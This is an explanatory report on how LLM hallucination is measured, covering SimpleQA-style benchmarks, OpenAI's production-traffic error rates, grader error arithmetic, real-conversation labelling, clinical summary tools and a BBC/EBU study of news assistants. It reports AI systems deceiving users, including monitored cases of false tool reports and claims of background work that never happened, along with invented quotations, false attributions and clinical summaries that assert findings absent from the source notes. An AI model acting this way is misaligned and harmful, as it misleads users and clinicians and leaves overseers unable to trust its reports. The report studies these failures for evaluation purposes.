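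AA-Omniscience is a partial response to this argument. Jackson and colleagues cite the paper, and they tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. They subtract one point for each error, which corresponds to a target of 0.5, but their instructions don't mention that target. The penalty was severe enough that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point, which would lower the implied target to one in three.

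Artificial Analysis has also put the guessing rate into its main Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Since October 2026, avoiding wrong answers on AA-Omniscience has counted for 5% of the index and accuracy on the same test for 10%. This is closer to what Kalai and colleagues wanted than a separate hallucination leaderboard would be. But other tests in the index, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, still score each task as passed or failed, so a model gains nothing by admitting that it can't complete one.

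Changing how benchmarks are scored may not be enough to make models more cautious. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but they don't show experimentally that different scoring leads developers to build more cautious models. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain on half of SimpleQA while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Google and OpenAI also compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their latest models have guessing rates of 4% and 59%. Grading may encourage guessing, but developers evidently have considerable freedom to train models not to guess.

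A stated target also helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer, and all of them consistently overstated it. Users might also dislike a well-calibrated model if it declined many questions they expected it to answer. The proposed scoring penalizes every error equally, although Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on how much harm the error could do. They chose explicit targets partly because that harm varies too much between uses to measure in a general test.

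### What the short format leaves out

Short answers are easy to mark consistently. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the automatic grader on only two. The format also makes it easy to ask the same question many times. When Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, the answers that a model repeated most often were more likely to be right, which suggests that its consistency is some indication of its reliability. Evaluators also don't have to divide a long reply into claims or decide which source to trust before they measure how often a model guesses.

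The difficulty filters, however, make the scores a poor estimate of how often models are wrong in general. Researchers selected the questions partly because models had failed them, so a 26% error rate on SimpleQA doesn't mean that users will get wrong answers to 26% of ordinary factual questions. *FACTS Parametric*, a test described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), has the same problem even though it began with questions that many users had shown interest in, because its designers kept only those that were difficult for models.

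The format also excludes tasks in which the model has to choose what to include. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions individually and as part of longer queries. The answers often differed. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, then get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where a question came in the query, and one wrong answer made another more likely. Even a perfect measure of short-answer recall would therefore miss some errors about the same facts in longer answers.

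These tests also don't cover errors in reading a supplied document or reporting the result of an action, because the model receives no documents and takes no actions. This is deliberate, since documents and tools would make it harder to tell what the model had remembered. A low score for guessing is therefore not evidence that a model will report a failed software test honestly.

### Do the questions match the circuit studies?

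The four conditions from the circuit studies were a named entity, an answer from memory, a short reply and the option to decline. Short-answer benchmarks meet the last three almost by design, although declining earns no credit in a headline accuracy score. A sample of published questions shows that they meet the first less consistently.

| Benchmark | Question, shortened | Named entity? |
|---|---|---|
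| SimpleQA | Whom did the linguist Bernard Comrie marry in 1985? | Yes, a person |
| SimpleQA | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Yes, an award |
| SimpleQA Verified | Where did David Hibbett take his first degree? | Yes, a person |
| SimpleQA Verified | What was the age gap between G. F. Watts and Ellen Terry? | Yes, two people |
| AA-Omniscience | Which county contained the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*? | Yes, a court case |
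| AA-Omniscience | Which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law? | Only the court; the case is the answer |
| AA-Omniscience | How many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult men? | No |
| AA-Omniscience | What is the heating value of coal coke? | No, only a material |

Wei et al. and Haas et al. print ten example questions between them in their opening tables, and each question names a person, place, work or other specific thing. A few need an extra step, such as subtracting one recalled date from another to find the age gap between Watts and Terry. PersonQA should fit the first condition at least as well, since all its questions concern people.

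AA-Omniscience has a wider mix of questions. The question about *Loveless v. Diehl* gives the model a case name to recognise, but the Privy Council question requires the model to supply one, as a lawyer's request for a supporting precedent does. The questions about arteries and coal coke contain no name like Michael Batkin's that could seem familiar or unfamiliar. The circuit evidence therefore applies most directly to SimpleQA and PersonQA, and a 59% guessing rate on AA-Omniscience can't be attributed to name recognition without experiments on the questions that don't supply a name.

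## How often do models err in ordinary conversations and long answers?

A reply in an ordinary conversation usually makes several claims, and a model can get most of them right and one badly wrong. Researchers therefore score longer answers claim by claim. OpenAI has done this for replies to real ChatGPT prompts, while Ren and colleagues labelled 400 real conversations by hand. Short-answer scores only loosely predict OpenAI's results.

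### Splitting an answer into claims

Evaluators measure a claim-level error rate by splitting each answer into separate claims and checking each one against sources. In large tests, a language model usually does both steps.

Evaluators can calculate an overall error rate by pooling the claims from all answers or by averaging the answers' individual rates. Suppose one answer contains two claims and another contains 38, and each contains one error. Pooling the claims gives two errors in 40, or 5%. Averaging the two answers' error rates, 50% and 2.6%, gives 26%. OpenAI defines its rate as a percentage of factual claims, which suggests that it pools them and so gives long answers more weight than short ones.

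OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests of long answers that take their prompts from two earlier benchmarks, FActScore and LongFact. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, uses requests for biographies of notable people and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. LongFact, from 2024, uses questions written by a language model, some requesting a detailed answer about a specific person, place or other thing and others about a broad concept. Many of these prompts name an entity, as the questions in the circuit studies do, but they don't specify which facts to include. An answer can omit a birth date that the model can't supply correctly, and the omission doesn't count as an error.

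Belikova and Rykov list two choices besides claim size that affect the error rate: how much context to add to each claim, and which statements to discard as unverifiable. For example, "He moved there in 1920" can't be checked without a name and a place, and "she was an inspiring figure" probably shouldn't count at all. Padding an answer with claims that are easy to get right can also lower the rate.

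### When the checker is wrong

OpenAI used its own model o3 to grade the public long-answer tests. One instance of o3 listed the factual claims in an answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other instances took the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full answer, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. o3 was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. Any bias towards its own answers would have improved its results, but it still did much worse than the newer models.

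A checker can accept a false claim or reject a true one. If e is the true share of wrong claims, m the share of wrong claims that the checker accepts, and f the share of right claims that it rejects, then

measured error rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

If a checker misses 20% of wrong claims and rejects 1% of right ones, it will measure an error rate of about 8.9% for a model whose true rate is 10%. For a model with a true rate of 1%, it will measure about 1.8%, and more than half of the errors it flags will be false alarms. The checker therefore makes the second model's error rate look like about a fifth of the first's, when it is actually a tenth.

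The formula also helps interpret very low scores. If a checker reports an error rate of 0.7%, it can't be rejecting much more than 0.7% of the true claims, because those rejections alone would push the rate higher. But the score doesn't limit how many false claims the checker could be accepting. A very low rate is therefore good evidence that the checker raises few false alarms, but much weaker evidence that it catches most errors.

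### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also tested its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model checked the replies for major and minor factual errors, and both it and the tested models could search the web. The table gives the results from a chart in OpenAI's system card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The two "gpt-5" models are the slower reasoning model and the faster one that handled most questions.

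| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model reduced its errors by saying less. Gpt-5-thinking made slightly fewer correct claims per reply than o3, but the difference is far too small to explain why it made so many fewer errors.

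The figures also give a rough idea of how serious the errors were. With 7.2 correct claims per reply and a 4.5% error rate, gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim for every three replies. If the errors were independent, about 29% of replies would contain at least one, but only 4.8% contained a major one. If all the wrong claims were in that 4.8% of replies, each would contain about seven, so most of the errors were probably minor. The same arithmetic gives slightly more than one wrong claim per reply for o3.

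To check its grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

That 75% agreement is hard to reconcile with the table if the claims were a random sample from these replies. The grader rejected at most 12.9% of any model's claims, so claims that it rejected and people accepted could make up no more than about 13% of the sample. In the remaining disagreements, at least 12% of all claims, people must have rejected what the grader accepted. This could fit OpenAI's account only if people disputed nearly every error that the grader found. More likely, the sample contained many more doubtful claims than ordinary replies do. In that case, the 75% doesn't measure the grader's accuracy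 on ordinary replies, which remains unknown.

This test also measures only one kind of hallucination. A web search can reveal a wrong date but not a model's false claim to have run a test. The 4.5% is best read as a rate of factual errors that leaves out many faithfulness errors.

### Lower rates on public prompts

On the public long-answer tests, also with search, gpt-5-thinking did much better. Another chart in OpenAI's system card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 0.7% of the model's claims were wrong on LongFact's questions about concepts, 0.8% on its questions about specific things, and 1.0% on FActScore's biographies. The figures for o3 were 4.5%, 5.1% and 5.7%.

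Both o3 and gpt-5-thinking made more errors on ChatGPT users' prompts than on the public ones, but the increase was proportionally larger for gpt-5-thinking. Its error rate was about a sixth of o3's on the public tests and slightly more than a third of o3's in production. The public tests alone would have overstated the improvement for users.

One possible reason is that the public tests ask about notable people and broad concepts, which many reliable web pages cover, while users also ask about obscure products, last week's news and their own calculations. OpenAI had also focused its training on open-ended factual prompts, which closely resemble those in the public tests. The grading differed too, since the production grader counted minor errors as well as major ones, while o3 judged whether each claim in the public tests was true or false. OpenAI's results don't separate the effects of these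 differences.

### Later system cards

OpenAI repeated the production test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. With search, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news.

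Aigazine, a news site, summarised the results and gave figures for three models. These figures are probably for answers with search, since the claim rate for GPT-5.2 is close to the one in the five fields.

| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The first row doesn't match OpenAI's August results for the same model. The share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of replies with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models, so an update could have changed the results, but a single update would be unlikely to push the two rates so far in opposite directions. A different set of prompts, or a grader that split replies into smaller claims, would explain the change more easily. Either way, the difference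 between 4.5% and 0.8% is not a sound measure of progress.

In its launch post, OpenAI described the improvement over GPT-5.1 more favorably, reporting that replies with errors were 30% less common. It ran these tests with search and the highest available reasoning effort, and warned that the grading models could make mistakes.

Search evidently reduces errors a great deal. The blogger stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, relayed figures that the news site Mashable had taken from OpenAI's documentation, apparently for answers without search: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It is unclear whether these are percentages of claims or of replies, but they are higher than both of Aigazine's figures for each model. They also show GPT-5.1 erring less often than GPT-5, the reverse of Aigazine's ranking.

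The same system card includes a second measure of production traffic, closer to a measure of fabrication, in which OpenAI monitored the models' written reasoning for deception in large samples from pre-release trials. OpenAI's definition of deception includes invented facts and citations, false reports about tools, and claims to be working in the background when no work was happening. It found deception in 7.7% of traffic for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It didn't publish a breakdown by type, so the share that consisted of invented sources is unknown. This kind of monitoring works best when the reasoning contradicts the reply. It is less suited to catching an unintentional error, such as a wrong date, because the same mistake may appear in both.

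OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no factuality test among its baseline safety evaluations. OpenAI did estimate how often GPT-5.4 would deceive users in representative traffic. It took real conversations with GPT-5.2, replaced the last reply with one from GPT-5.4, and labelled the new reply automatically. The same procedure could presumably also estimate factual errors.

When OpenAI resumed reporting factuality, it had changed the prompts. For GPT-5.5, it reported performance on "cases flagged by users", and it used the same heading for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, explains the method. OpenAI collects conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, has the new model answer, and records whether the reply contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer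 errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason.

OpenAI warns that these error rates are probably much higher than the true rate in production, because it chose conversations in which a model had already made errors. SimpleQA's annotators similarly kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. Selecting for past errors can also bias comparisons between models. If many of the flagged replies came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test overrepresents Sol's failures, and a new model could score better than Sol without being more accurate overall.

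Flagging also depends on the user noticing the error. People are likely to report a wrong answer about their own employer or a film they have just seen, but less likely to report an invented study with a plausible title unless they try to find it. A test built from users' reports will therefore tend to miss the most convincing fabrications.

How much a new model improves depends on which prompts OpenAI tests it on. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. In conversations that users had flagged, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims.

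OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". These scores probably measure something different from the 4.5% and 12.7% that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking and o3 in 2025, though the numbers are close. The post lists the benchmark among its alignment results and also reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores.

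Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the post to show that the published scores also changed, Astra's from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that its corrections reflected its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card contained "barely any details" about the benchmark and omitted even the number of test items.

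GPT-5.2 is therefore the last model in this sequence for which OpenAI published error rates in representative conversations. OpenAI's later tests suggest that newer models make fewer factual errors, but they don't show the current rate in ordinary use.

### Reading 400 real conversations

OpenAI publishes error rates without the conversations behind them, so outsiders can't see what kinds of errors the models made. Ren and colleagues released their labelled data as a benchmark called AuthenHallu. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the data is still useful for seeing what kinds of errors occur when people ask whatever they like.

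The researchers used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection. Besides limiting the language and the number of exchanges, they removed unsafe content, duplicates, conversations with redacted text, and those with a message shorter than three words or longer than 156. This left about 48,000 conversations. They grouped the users' opening messages into 45 clusters by similarity and had GPT-4o name each cluster from its most distinctive words. Dropping the clusters that were mainly about stories or code left 24 clusters and about 25,600 conversations. They sampled 400 of these in proportion to cluster size, choosing the conversations closest to each cluster's centre.

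Of the 800 replies, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination, and 157 of those conflicted with facts. Only nine conflicted with the model's own words. The share is probably higher in longer chats, because a model has little chance to contradict itself in two exchanges. The replies were also short, averaging 134 tokens, or around 100 words.

The rate varied by topic, reaching 60.0% for "Math & Number Problems", almost twice the overall figure. Questions about time also produced many errors. In one math question, a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat. The model set up the right equation but simplified it wrongly and changed its figures from one line to the next. The annotators labelled this as a conflict with the model's own words.

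Not all fact-conflicting errors involve a forgotten fact about a named person, place or work. In another example, a user asked whether an object that falls from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy that an object gains when lifted to that height. The model wrongly answered no, then gave the same formula for both energies, so its explanation contained the information needed to answer correctly.

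The labels are less certain than the exact counts make them seem. Three trained annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations with only moderate agreement, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. A single annotator then labelled the other 200, so half the benchmark depends on one person's judgement.

### What the filters removed

Dropping stories and code had the largest visible effect, removing about 22,000 of the 48,000 conversations. Most fiction has no right answer, but people can often check code. Errors in code may also take forms that are rare in a chat about history, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Removing these conversations probably increased the share of errors that conflict with general facts.

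Removing redacted conversations probably had the opposite effect. The creators of the original collection had hidden some personal names to protect privacy, and a question about a hidden name is hard to check. By leaving out these conversations, Ren and colleagues probably lost many questions about named people, the kind that the circuit studies examined most closely. They give only the total that survived all the early filters, so the size of this loss is unknown.

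The 156-word limit also excludes most conversations in which a user pastes in a contract or a long email, so AuthenHallu contains little evidence about errors models make while reading documents. Its mix of errors therefore reflects short, general questions from 2023. Because the three filters skew that mix in different directions, it can't give a precise share for all conversations, either in 2023 or now.

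Two other benchmarks draw on real conversations. HaluEval-Wild keeps only difficult queries, so its error rates are high by design. WildHallucinations tests models on entities that users have mentioned in real chats. Its subjects are realistic, but researchers write the prompts, which all request information about an entity. It can therefore measure how accurately models describe the things people talk about, but not how often people ask for such descriptions.

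### Do short-answer scores predict these results?

Evidence from OpenAI's models suggests that SimpleQA results only loosely match error rates in production. The next table ranks four of these models on SimpleQA and on the August 2025 production test, with 1 for the fewest errors. The SimpleQA figures come from OpenAI and show wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | Rank on SimpleQA | Rank by wrong claims in production | Rank by replies with a major error |
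|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 46% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The model that ranked first on SimpleQA also did best in production, but o3 ranked second on SimpleQA and had the most replies with a major error in production. SimpleQA scores are also a poor guide to the size of the differences between models. Gpt-5-thinking and o3 had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA, 55% and 54%, yet o3's share of wrong claims in production was nearly three times as high. A much larger store of obscure facts therefore doesn't explain why gpt-5-thinking was more reliable in conversation.

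Part of the mismatch must come from search, which the models could use in production but not on SimpleQA. A model that recalls facts poorly can still do well if it searches and uses the results accurately. But search doesn't seem to explain all of the mismatch, because the public long-answer tests produced an even stranger ranking.

The smallest GPT-5 reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, answered only 11% of SimpleQA questions correctly. On the long-answer tests with search, no more than 2.1% of its claims were wrong, compared with at least 4.5% of o3's. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 reasoning models also had significantly lower error rates than o3 and o4-mini when none of them could search. Nano had far less factual knowledge than o3 but still had a lower error rate in long answers, probably because a long answer can leave facts out, and nano had learned to leave out more of those it was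 likely to get wrong.

If so, the error rate on SimpleQA should predict long-answer performance better than accuracy does, because a model can lower its error rate by declining to guess. The results support this to some extent. All three GPT-5 reasoning models had lower error rates than o3 and o4-mini on SimpleQA and also did better on long answers. But o4-mini made fewer errors than o3 on all three long-answer tests with search, even though it got 75% of SimpleQA questions wrong and o3 got 46% wrong.

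GPT-5.5, a later model, showed a similar mismatch. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports that it had a guessing rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, along with 57% accuracy, the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded at the time. Yet OpenAI's system card described its individual claims as about 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. If that means a literal increase in the share of correct claims, it can't apply to ordinary replies, because a model that was already right more than 81% of the time would end up above 100%. The figure makes more sense if it describes difficult conversations that users had flagged, or a reduction in errors. Even so, a model that almost always guesses on hard short questions had become more accurate in difficult conversations.

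All of this evidence comes from one company, which chose the prompts and wrote the grading instructions. The production test included only four models, so one swap changes the ranking a lot. But the results agree with Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' finding that a model can answer a question correctly on its own and get the same fact wrong in a longer reply. A good SimpleQA score is some evidence that a model knows obscure facts, but much weaker evidence that it will get them right in a long answer.

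### Can detectors find the errors that occur in use?

Many teams build detectors, which are programs that flag likely hallucinations in a model's output, and test them on errors that researchers created on purpose. A detector that does well on these errors can still miss the ones that models make by themselves. Belikova and Rykov infer this in *Mycelium* from how researchers build the benchmarks. They did not test the same detectors on both kinds of error.

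Their review does give reasons to expect one. Detectors trained on labelled examples often do better on similar data but transfer less well to other models, subjects and definitions of error. Some detectors rely on a model's internal signals, which may change with the next version. A benchmark that labels each output only as hallucinated or not can't show whether a detector catches invented additions but misses contradictions.

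Ren and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to find the natural hallucinations in AuthenHallu and concluded that even advanced models did not perform well enough for real use. But they had no matching set of synthetic errors, so we can't tell whether the models struggled because the errors were natural or for another reason, such as the ambiguity that led their human annotators to disagree.

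The one experiment in *Mycelium* shows how hard a fair comparison would be. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English outputs in which several people had marked the erroneous text. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them from 0 to 1 against the marks that most of the others agreed on. The average score was 0.288 when the marks had to match exactly and 0.653 when overlapping characters earned credit. When the reference included everything that any of the others had marked, the exact-match score fell to 0.071.

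Belikova and Rykov propose a more forgiving measure, which accepts a mark if it lies entirely inside a passage marked in the reference. Under this measure, the score rose from 0.410 with the narrower reference to 0.750 with the broader one. But they show that marking a single character in each faulty passage gets a perfect score while covering about 3% of the text. They recommend reporting the measure alongside a measure of overlap.

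These boundary problems could give a detector a lower exact-match score on natural errors than on synthetic ones, even if it finds both equally often. A researcher who inserts a mistake knows exactly where it starts and ends, but people who mark a model's own mistakes often disagree about their boundaries.

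## What goes wrong when the model works from a document?

When someone gives a model a contract or a patient's notes, the answer should come from that text. The model has to find the right passage and keep to it, and anything it recalls from training can do harm if the document is newer or more specific. For example, in May 2025 Google's Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. Trump had already been re-elected, and the White House page that Gemini cited had the correct information. Relying on text written before the election would explain the mistake, but the study can't confirm that.

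Supplying the right text usually helps. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, researchers had a model check the same 213 prescriptions with and without reference information about the drugs. The information cut the number of prescriptions that received hallucinated advice from 42 to ten. Wrong doses and false indications together fell from 26 to two, but interaction errors only halved, from 16 to eight. Most of those eight involved more than two drugs, and the researchers suspect that the model goes beyond the text when the information on several drugs overlaps.

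### How an answer departs from its source

The simplest error is adding a detail that isn't in the document. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool that several hospitals in Taiwan built to draft notes for the next shift. During testing, the model sometimes gave an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required a nurse to check every note. They still considered the risk unacceptable, so the system now displays vital signs directly from the record.

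A model can also add a false detail by inferring too much from the document. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, a model rewrote 60 heart-scan reports for patients. One rewritten report wrongly stated that the patient needed a pacemaker, which the model had inferred from a single abnormality in the heart's electrical signals.

Other answers contradict the source. Wael Salloum, a cofounder of the clinical AI company Mendel, told MDedge about summaries that listed "no known drug allergies" for patients who had such allergies. Sometimes the model keeps the source's words but changes how they relate. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were meant to punish the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

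A model can also attribute a statement to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed those words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. A program that only checked whether the quotation appeared in the article would have missed the error.

Finally, a model can describe a file it never received. None of that description is based on the file's contents, even if some of it turns out to be true.

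### How benchmarks score faithfulness

Two public benchmarks measure how well models keep to a supplied text. Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents, asks each model to summarize the same passages using only what they contain. A separate classifier judges whether each summary is consistent with its passage, and the main score is the share of summaries judged inconsistent.

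Google's FACTS Grounding, from the same suite as FACTS Parametric, uses longer documents and more varied requests, including questions and rewriting tasks. Several language models judge the replies. They first reject those that don't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining ones.

The first of those two steps addresses a weakness of any test that measures only consistency. A model can produce a faithful summary by copying two sentences and leaving out everything important. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length and answer rate, which makes this strategy easier to spot but doesn't penalise it.

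Both benchmarks also score whole replies rather than separate claims, which puts longer replies at a disadvantage. They depend on automatic judges, which can flag hallucinations where there are none.

The largest gap between these tests and ordinary use is that the evaluators choose the document. A hospital patient may have hundreds of notes, and software has to select which ones the model reads. A model could score perfectly on both benchmarks and still write a dangerous summary because the software left out the note about an allergy.

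### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied such a tool, Epic IP Insights, in a 2026 preprint. It is part of the widely used Epic software for patient records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters across a seven-hospital system. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes.

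The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into small factual units and checked them for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where its labels matched physicians' labels on 96.95% of 295 units. The detector then flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in the remaining 671 summaries, or about seven of the roughly 60 units in an average summary.

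Yesil Science describes this as nearly one in eight facts being "fabricated", which overstates the evidence. A flagged unit could be a contradiction or a misplaced date rather than an invention, and physicians did not review most of the units the detector flagged. If the detector disagreed with physicians as often in the full set as in the five validation summaries, about 3% of its verdicts would be wrong. The true rate would then be about 8.7% if all those mistakes were false alarms, or 14.8% if all were missed errors. Five summaries are also too few to show that the detector works equally well on every kind of patient.

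The 5.8% figure is harder to interpret. Hospital notes repeat one another, so a good summary doesn't need to draw on all of them, but it will miss any fact that appears only in an unread note. The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two different summaries can both be accurate, but a doctor who sees only one won't know what the other would have included.

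An earlier evaluation found a much lower error rate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. Counting by sentence should have raised the rate, because a sentence often contains several facts. The rate could be lower because the notes came from 18 experimental set-ups rather than a product in daily use, or because people rather than software made the judgments.

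The studies also disagree about how serious such errors are. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the hallucinations they found could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of 100 summaries by GPT-4, a model that is now very old. But the errors averaged only 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and just three scored 4 or more.

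Fabrications may be worse than other errors. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes 19 hallucinations in summaries from a Japanese hospital, classified using Asgari and colleagues' criteria. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context, but these numbers are too small to confirm a difference.

Doctors are supposed to catch these mistakes before they reach a patient's file. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a trial of another tool inside Epic, on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited the AI's drafts less than drafts by physicians, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts. In Bodanki and colleagues' survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. That share is worryingly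 high given a flagged rate near 12%, though Yesil Science treats it as a sign of distrust.

### A harmful error with no unfamiliar name

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 replies from a system that advised primary care clinicians in Africa based on their notes. Evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of the replies. In one, the model wrote that a patient had no signs of dehydration, but the clinical note didn't mention hydration.

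Suppose the patient is a two-year-old, and the note lists three days of diarrhoea, vomiting since last night, a temperature of 38.1 °C and a clear chest. The clinician may have found signs of dehydration, found none, or not looked. The model can faithfully say only that the note contains no record of hydration, which would prompt someone to examine the child. Instead, it writes "no signs of dehydration". A colleague who takes over reads this as an examination result and sends the child home without rehydration treatment. If the child is dehydrated, the delay could be fatal.

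In this hypothetical case, the error has little to do with whether the model recognises an entity. Diarrhoea and dehydration are familiar medical terms, and the note names no person, place or work that the model might not know. The model could not learn what the clinician saw from medical knowledge. The phrase "no signs of dehydration" probably appears in many notes about children with diarrhoea, which would make it a likely continuation whether or not anyone had checked. The model does not need to refuse the whole request, since it can complete the summary and leave that finding open.

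Some errors in the study were closer to the entity setting. Evaluators gave enough detail to classify 30 of the 50 hallucinations, and 14 of those 30 involved a misidentified drug or a misread abbreviation. In one, the model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision, but the clinician meant "fair general condition". An unfamiliar abbreviation is somewhat like an unfamiliar name, although the surrounding note should have helped the model interpret it.

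### AI assistants and the news

The BBC and the EBU tested assistants that find their own documents. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

The study found a significant problem in 45% of replies. This figure includes missing links and context, although news reports often treat it as an error rate. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of replies, and significant accuracy problems, the closest category to hallucination, affected 20%. Gemini raised the total a great deal, with a significant problem in 76% of its replies, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three products.

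Gemini's main fault was crediting outlets without evidence. When Canada's CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini gave a list of causes "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC. Evaluators found unsupported or uncheckable attributions like this in 54% of Gemini's replies and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The test may have encouraged them, because each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". The BBC and EBU suspect that Gemini responded by naming the outlet without using its reporting. Few ordinary users would add such an instruction, so sourcing errors may be less common in everyday use.

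Fabrication is easier to measure in quotations. Of 1,053 replies with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity gave a statement attributed to a city council spokesperson that the BBC couldn't find anywhere. It also changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". The change would have been reasonable in a paraphrase, but it made the direct quotation false.

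Perplexity made an error with the same logic as the dehydration error when the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It found nothing about a salute on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the website, Musk had not given one.

The questions that most often led to problems were mostly not about obscure facts. The table gives some of the highest and lowest problem rates in the BBC/EBU study, excluding sourcing problems.

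| Question | Replies with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Why did the US bomb Yemen? | 46% |
| Why does Zelensky not wear suits? | 16% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

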